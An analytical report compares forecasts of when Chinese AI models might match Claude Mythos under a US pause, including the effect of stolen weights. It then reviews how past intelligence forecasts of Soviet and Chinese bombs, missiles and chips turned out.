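On May 5, Amodei estimated that China was six to 12 months behind (Fortune 2026), and he treated that lag as the time China would take to catch up. American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'* quotes him as adding that there was roughly that much time to fix the flaws Mythos had found. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities* quotes him as saying that Chinese models "will catch up by that time". Counted from May 5, his estimate implies they would catch up between early November 2026 and early May 2027.

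Zhipu's chief executive told Elon Musk in June that the company's GLM models would be in the same class as Mythos before the first quarter of 2027, according to *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (Udinmwen, 2026). In April, the forecasting group Sentinel's average forecast for when an open-source model would reach the level of Mythos was December 15, 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. Sentinel later gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the ECI by March 2027.

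Bessent was more confident in the American lead. According to The Edge Singapore, he called Mythos a "step function change" after which "it's very difficult to catch up", but he gave no number of months in the quoted remarks.

Mythos was harder to match than most new models. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build a working attack, and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend. A follower that usually trails by seven months would therefore take 14 months to match it, until June 2027, and one that usually trails by five would take a year. For hacking, these dates are closer to the end of Amodei's window than to the beginning.

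SemiAnalysis found a trend that suggests an earlier match. It divides recent AI history into eras that each begin when a leading laboratory makes an important advance. In each era, it found, open models took half as long as in the one before to match the first closed model. If that pattern held and Mythos began a new era, an open model would have been due to match it within a few months. But the trend covers only a few eras, and the time cannot keep halving for long.

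By early December, whether China had matched Mythos depended on the test. PC Format's *Szybko poszło. Chiny ponoć już mają AI porównywalną w niektórych scenariuszach* (2026) reported at the end of June that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, with suitable prompts, found software flaws about as well as Mythos on selected tasks. That was less than three months after Mythos was announced, but GLM-5.2 was still behind in general use.

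In July, Kimi K3 was almost four ECI points below Mythos in general ability, but K3.1 Pro may have caught up in October. The closed US model that K3.1 Pro matched in 93 days must have come out in late July or early August. If that model was at least as strong as Fable 5, which scored within a point of Mythos, Moonshot matched Mythos in about six and a half months. But the US model could have been a smaller and cheaper one, which would make the match much weaker evidence that Moonshot had caught up with Mythos.

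Sentinel's 73% looks cautious given that Moonshot's models had been gaining 13.8 points a year. At that rate, one of them would reach 160 between late September and mid-November, depending on whether the projection starts from K3's score or from the slightly lower trend line.

Hacking is harder to judge because Moonshot deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro's ability to write attacks before releasing it. Amodei's window has five months left, and Zhipu's deadline is the end of December.

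### What stolen weights would change

All these forecasts assume that followers have to build their own models. A follower that stole the best American model would match the paused frontier almost at once, but would still need time to overtake it, because the stolen weights would not give it the data and practice tasks used to train the model, or the chips to train a successor.

In *AI 2027*, stealing Agent-2 puts DeepCent about a month behind OpenBrain. DeepCent then has to get the model running efficiently, and by August it has trained it further. But it has fallen back to two months behind. It is still advancing at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips.

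In the earlier example, a follower starting 12 points behind a halted leader took a little over eight months to match it and about a year to get 4 points ahead. If that follower steals the leader's weights on the first day, it matches the leader immediately but still needs four months to get 4 points ahead, because its research adds 1 point a month. If the stolen model made that research 50% faster, roughly the effect *AI 2027* expects from the theft of an earlier model, the follower would need less than three months. Without that speedup, a follower whose research added only 0.4 points a month would need ten months after the theft to get 4 points ahead.

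A follower could pass the leader sooner on particular tasks. Moonshot took about 14 weeks to turn K3 into K3.1 Pro, using the same base model. Abacus.AI took about six weeks after K3's release to build a version that outscored it on a coding benchmark. Both companies could use the weights openly, but a follower that stole a model's weights could do the same kind of training if it had enough chips.

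A halt might also make theft more attractive. In *AI 2027*, China's leaders expect to succeed in stealing a model only once, so they hesitate between taking the current one and waiting for a better one. They would have no reason to wait if a halt meant that no better model was coming.

On the other hand, the AI Futures Project thinks that American companies could use a slowdown to improve their security. If they raced to superhuman AI with today's defences, China might get it almost as soon as they did. Slowing down could leave the United States with a longer lead than racing would. This depends on the companies improving their defences before anyone steals their existing models.

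The one-year forecast is therefore best read as applying only if no theft occurs. If there were a one-in-four chance of theft at the start of a halt, the average catch-up time would fall from 12 months to nine. But nine months would be a poor forecast, because the follower would catch up either almost at once or after about a year.

### The forecasts compared

Opponents of a pause, such as Johnson and Bessent, have mostly not said how many months China would need to catch up. The people in the table who do give numbers don't forecast how long a follower would need to pass a paused US frontier.

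| Forecast | Number | Target | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | About 12 months | Match a halted US frontier | Much of China's progress comes from US models and algorithms |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | About 2–3 months | Match a leader that goes back to a weaker model | China has stolen a US model and automated much of its research |
| AI Futures Project, *Why America Wins* | 3–6 months behind through 2028 | Neither; a lag behind a moving frontier | China pools its chips, and US chip controls stay leaky |
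| Anthropic, first scenario | 12–24 months behind in 2028 | Neither; a lag behind a moving frontier | The US tightens chip controls and curbs distillation |
| Anthropic, second scenario | A few months behind in 2028 | Neither; a lag behind a moving frontier | The US does not act |
| Amodei, in Fortune | 6–12 months from May 2026 | Match Mythos | The time to catch up equals the lag |
| Zhipu's chief executive, in Udinmwen | Before the first quarter of 2027 | Match Mythos | The company's own plans succeed |
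| Sentinel, April 2026 | December 15, 2026 (90% range May 2026 to May 2028) | Match Mythos with an open-source model | US laboratories keep releasing models |
| Sentinel, later forecast | 73% by March 2027 | Reach 160 on the ECI | US laboratories keep releasing models |

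## How past forecasts of rivals' progress turned out

American officials have tried several times to predict how soon a rival would match a new technology. The United States has since declassified many of its Cold War estimates, so anyone can compare them with what the Soviet Union and China went on to do. Forecasts of Chinese chipmaking under US export controls are more recent and more closely related to AI, but harder to score.

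### The Soviet atomic bomb

The first forecasts of a Soviet atomic bomb came before the United States had built one. In the autumn of 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who led the government's wartime research, wrote that the Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. The next spring General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, argued that the Soviets would need twenty years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949.

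Bush and Conant came close in forecasting when a rival would have the bomb. Their forecast was one or two years too early if counted from when they wrote, but its upper figure was right to within about six weeks if counted from the first American test, in July 1945.

Groves knew more about the American project than anyone, but he had a low opinion of Soviet industry, which American industrialists encouraged. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes a meeting on June 1, 1945, at which executives whose companies had built the American plants estimated how long the Soviets would take to copy them. The president of DuPont said a plutonium plant like the one at Hanford would take at least four or five years if the Soviets already had the basic plans. The president of Westinghouse thought a plant that separated uranium for a bomb electromagnetically would take at least three years with German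 help. Union Carbide's vice president said a plant that separated it by gaseous diffusion would take at least ten.

None of these figures is close to Groves's twenty years. He seems to have been thinking of the whole American effort. In 1948 he told the public that the Soviets would need a decade even with complete blueprints, and that the drawings for the Oak Ridge plants alone would weigh more than 230 tons. But a country needs only one route to a bomb. The Soviets took the plutonium route, which DuPont's president had estimated would take four or five years, and their spies had supplied many details of the American programme. Houghton calls Groves's error mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a rival will do things the way you did.

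Physicists mostly gave shorter forecasts for the first Soviet atomic bomb. Leo Szilard told Congress in 1945 that it might take six years, and in 1946 Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five. The historian Michael Gordin notes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer forecasts. One reason was that few outsiders knew Groves had bought up 97% of the world's known uranium.

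The CIA made its first forecast in October 1946 and returned to the question regularly.

| Date of the forecast | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| September 20, 1949 | – | Mid-1953 |

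The CIA issued its last forecast of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb three weeks after the first Soviet test, before its analysts knew about the test. The agency's historian Donald Steury observes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) that the forecasts became more precise but less accurate as the analysts worked on them. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told Congress afterwards that the error was only "a few months". That is roughly true of the earliest date the CIA thought possible, but the date it thought most probable was wrong by nearly four years.

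### Uranium, spies and Stalin

The CIA's analysts based their forecast mainly on the Soviet Union's uranium supply. The country had no high-grade ore, and prewar geological surveys suggested that it had little ore of any kind. The analysts reasoned that without enough uranium, German scientists and stolen designs would not help the Soviets much.

The analysts had evidence to the contrary. In early 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use on such a scale except in making uranium metal, and the analysts calculated that the shipments were enough to make 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But a programme of that size would need more ore than they believed the Soviet Union had, so they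 concluded that the programme was going badly. In fact the Soviets had been mining usable deposits in the Urals since 1946.

By July 1949 the evidence was better, but it pointed to the wrong kind of reactor. A State Department note on that month's estimate reported definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons. If the Soviets relied on heavy water alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. The note reported "not even low grade rumors" that they were making graphite, which other reactors use instead. The plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor near Chelyabinsk, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

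Espionage explains between a quarter and a half of the error. It saved the Soviets a year or two, according to Burr (2009). Without it, their first test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951, still two or three years before the CIA's most probable date. In 1950 the CIA still believed that espionage had not helped the Soviets at all.

The rest comes from uranium and political priority, which are hard to separate. Gordin thinks Groves was right about what would slow the Soviets down, including the shortage of uranium and their ruined heavy industry. But Groves left out Stalin, who could force an impoverished country to search Central Asia for ore and could strip factories from Eastern Europe. Because cost didn't matter to Stalin, he could use ore containing only 1 or 2% uranium, which would otherwise be a poor basis for a bomb programme.

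Steury adds that the Soviets had the "incalculable advantage" of knowing that a bomb would work. They still took longer than the Americans. The Manhattan Project took three and a half years, and Gordin notes that no country has since built a bomb in less time. Stalin's all-out effort took four years, although Soviet physicists had started on the theory during the war. That is a small difference considering how much poorer the Soviet Union was.

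### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced the first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, and two months later it launched Sputnik. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets would soon have far more of these missiles than the United States. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode, Bird and Bird compare the official estimate of February 1960 with the actual number of launchers.

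| | Actual launchers | Air Force's forecast | Intelligence agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The agencies' forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. According to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1959), the forecast depended critically on a judgment about Soviet goals. The analysts calculated that the Soviets would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers to severely damage American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. Building that many by 1961 would take a crash programme, and they saw no sign of one, so they assumed that Moscow wanted a smaller but still substantial force. Their range ran from the output of one missile factory to that of two.

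Nobody had found an operational launch site outside the test range, even after a working group had reviewed about 95 suspected sites by April 1960. An expert panel had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test flights by July 1959 but had seen only 15 by late August. CIA analysts estimated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to half a million construction workers, who would have been hard to hide. But U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the country, so the missiles could have been there.

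The first fully successful satellite mission, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Satellite evidence led the agencies to cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers in September 1961. The CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) explained that the first Soviet missile was probably too cumbersome to deploy widely, so in about 1958 Moscow had decided to build only a few and wait for a better model. The agencies now expected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, while the Air Force still expected 250. The actual number was 91.

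The analysts had been roughly right that the Soviet Union could build missiles in large numbers, but they had misjudged its priorities. Moscow had put Europe first. By the same estimate, the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO countries in Europe.

Self-interest made the error worse. In the next estimate, the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, forecast about 200 launchers for mid-1961. The Army and Navy forecast about 50, which was still 12 times the actual number. Khrushchev added to the error by boasting that his country was mass-producing the missiles. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* describes later alarms in which the United States rushed to close a supposed gap and later learned that the Soviet Union had been struggling to catch up.

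### The Chinese atomic bomb

American analysts knew by 1960 that China was working on a nuclear bomb and that its alliance with Moscow was breaking down. Soviet technicians left that year. A State Department official wrote that China had nevertheless learned enough to eventually produce a weapon on its own (Burr 2014, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*).

The timing of China's first test was much less clear. In 1962 the intelligence agencies thought that China could test a bomb in early 1963, but that the test would more probably come after 1963, perhaps several years after. The Air Force disagreed and forecast a test in 1963 or 1964. In July 1963, after seeing new photographs of a reactor at Baotou, the agencies concluded that the Chinese programme was more ambitious than they had thought and that a test was possible by early 1964. One State Department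 analyst called this estimate "the most optimistic plausible view" and noted that most of those who had approved it privately expected a later date.

On August 26, 1964, the CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* concluded that a Chinese test before the end of the year was possible but that a later one was more likely. Satellite photographs showed that a test site at Lop Nor could be ready in about two months. But the only plutonium reactor US intelligence had found, at Baotou, had probably started up in early 1964, and in late 1963 at the earliest. Making a bomb would take at least 18 months from start-up, so one using Baotou's plutonium could not be ready before mid-1965. The paper acknowledged that preparing a test site without a bomb was "incongruous", but attributed this to uneven progress between parts of the programme.

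China tested its bomb on October 16, 51 days later. By then the State Department had changed its view. On September 29, Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced that China might test a bomb soon, and NZPA-Reuter's *Chinese A-Blast Expected Soon* reported that officials thought the test could come as early as October 1.

China's first bomb contained enriched uranium and no plutonium. American analysts knew about the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, but they thought it was unfinished and, in 1963, that it would be too small. They had made the same kind of mistake with the Soviet bomb in 1949, when they tracked heavy water and missed that the Soviet reactor used graphite.

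This case is also the closest of the four to a follower losing its source of help. China had to finish its bomb without Soviet technicians, which took about four years.

### Chinese chips after the 2022 controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. For processors, the equipment rules covered manufacturing generations of about 14 nanometres and below, where smaller numbers mean more transistors in the same area. A month earlier Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible. He was stating an aim and gave no date, but the threshold implied that the controls could hold Chinese factories at roughly 14 nanometres.

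The Chinese manufacturer SMIC had already passed it. In July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, reported finding a 7-nanometre SMIC processor in a bitcoin-mining machine. The report got limited attention. In late August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei caused an uproar when it began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC chip.

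The Netherlands had not allowed ASML to sell its newest lithography machines to China, so SMIC used an older type and exposed the same layer several times, which is slower and wastes more chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC had made 7-nanometre chips with the older type in 2018, so SMIC knew the method worked.

Three weeks after the phone came out, Raimondo told Congress that she had no evidence China could make such chips "at scale". This was a more useful claim than the threshold in the rules, and it has partly held up. By 2026 Huawei was making AI chips in large numbers, though far fewer than Nvidia, and memory had become a bigger obstacle than processors. The forecast that the controls would keep China from making the chip proved wrong within a year, but those who took the phone as proof that the controls had failed were too hasty, since DeepSeek's founder still named compute as his company's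 main constraint three years later.

### Where the forecasters went wrong

The errors followed a pattern. Forecasters mostly predicted that a rival's first bomb or first advanced chip would come later than it did, and that hundreds of missiles would come sooner than they did. A first example needs only one success, and a determined government can concentrate its resources on it, while large numbers require factories, money and a reason to keep going. For AI, matching a paused frontier is more like building the first bomb, because one good model is enough. Running millions of copies of that model, or building up the compute to go well beyond it, is more like deploying missiles.

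Another common fault was to watch one route too closely. Suppose that a follower has three independent ways of reaching its goal, and that each has a 20% chance of working by a certain date. The chance that at least one works is

$$1-0.8^3\approx 0.49$$

An analyst who followed only the most visible route would estimate 20%. A follower in AI also has several routes, including its own research, more chips, distillation and theft. These routes are not independent, because all except theft of a finished model need compute for training. The true probability would therefore be lower than the formula gives, but still higher than the probability for any one route.

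Forecasters also confused rivals' abilities with their intentions, which led them to both underestimate and overestimate progress. Groves told Congress in October 1945 that another country would need 5 to 20 years, depending entirely on how hard it tried. By November his estimate was 15 to 20 years if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy. His October range came closer to the eventual outcome than his later estimates did. In the missile forecasts, the agencies assumed an effort that Moscow never made. A forecast is less likely to hide such an assumption if it gives separate dates for a normal effort and a crash programme.

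Bad forecasts of the Soviet atomic bomb looked better than they were because they didn't specify what they were predicting. Gordin points out that "five years" could mean five years to a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile, and that people who gave that figure in 1945 were still giving it in 1949. They were confident because they agreed on the number, though their reasons differed and sometimes contradicted each other.

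A surprise could then push estimates too far the other way. In October 1949, weeks after learning of the Soviet test, the US Air Force thought the Soviets could already drop atomic bombs on the north-western United States. According to Burr, the Soviets had only a handful of usable bombs at the end of 1951 and didn't make them in quantity until 1953. Estimates of China's lag in AI swung similarly after DeepSeek released R1.

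### How far the comparison goes

The leader did not stop in any of these cases. For the two bombs this matters less than it seems to, because the follower was trying to build a working bomb, and further American progress did not change that goal. A halt could change the follower's motives, though. Mao told his colleagues in 1956 that China needed the atomic bomb if it didn't want to be bullied, and the American arsenal kept growing while China worked. A country whose rival had stopped might feel less pressure, or might see a chance to get ahead.

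A bomb test also leaves no doubt that a country has succeeded. On September 3, 1949, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris, and within three weeks scientists had dated the explosion to within a few days. AI has no equivalent event, so people could still disagree in December 2026 about whether a Chinese model had matched Claude Mythos.

Outsiders can see more of Chinese AI than they could of the Soviet bomb program, since the leading companies publish papers and often release their models' weights. But compute is the scarce input, and estimates of China's supply depend partly on guesses about how many chips are smuggled in, much as estimates of Soviet uranium depended on mines that nobody in the West had seen. A Chinese company could also become more secretive if it thought it was about to take the lead.

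Four cases are too few to yield an average error, and they are not a fair sample. Governments investigate the forecasts that embarrass them, so historians have written more about the missile gap than about estimates that proved accurate. An error of a few months also matters more over a shorter period. The August 1964 estimate was wrong by at least two and a half months, which made little difference to a programme that had run for years. If a forecast said a follower would catch up in 12 months, the same error would be about a fifth of that time.
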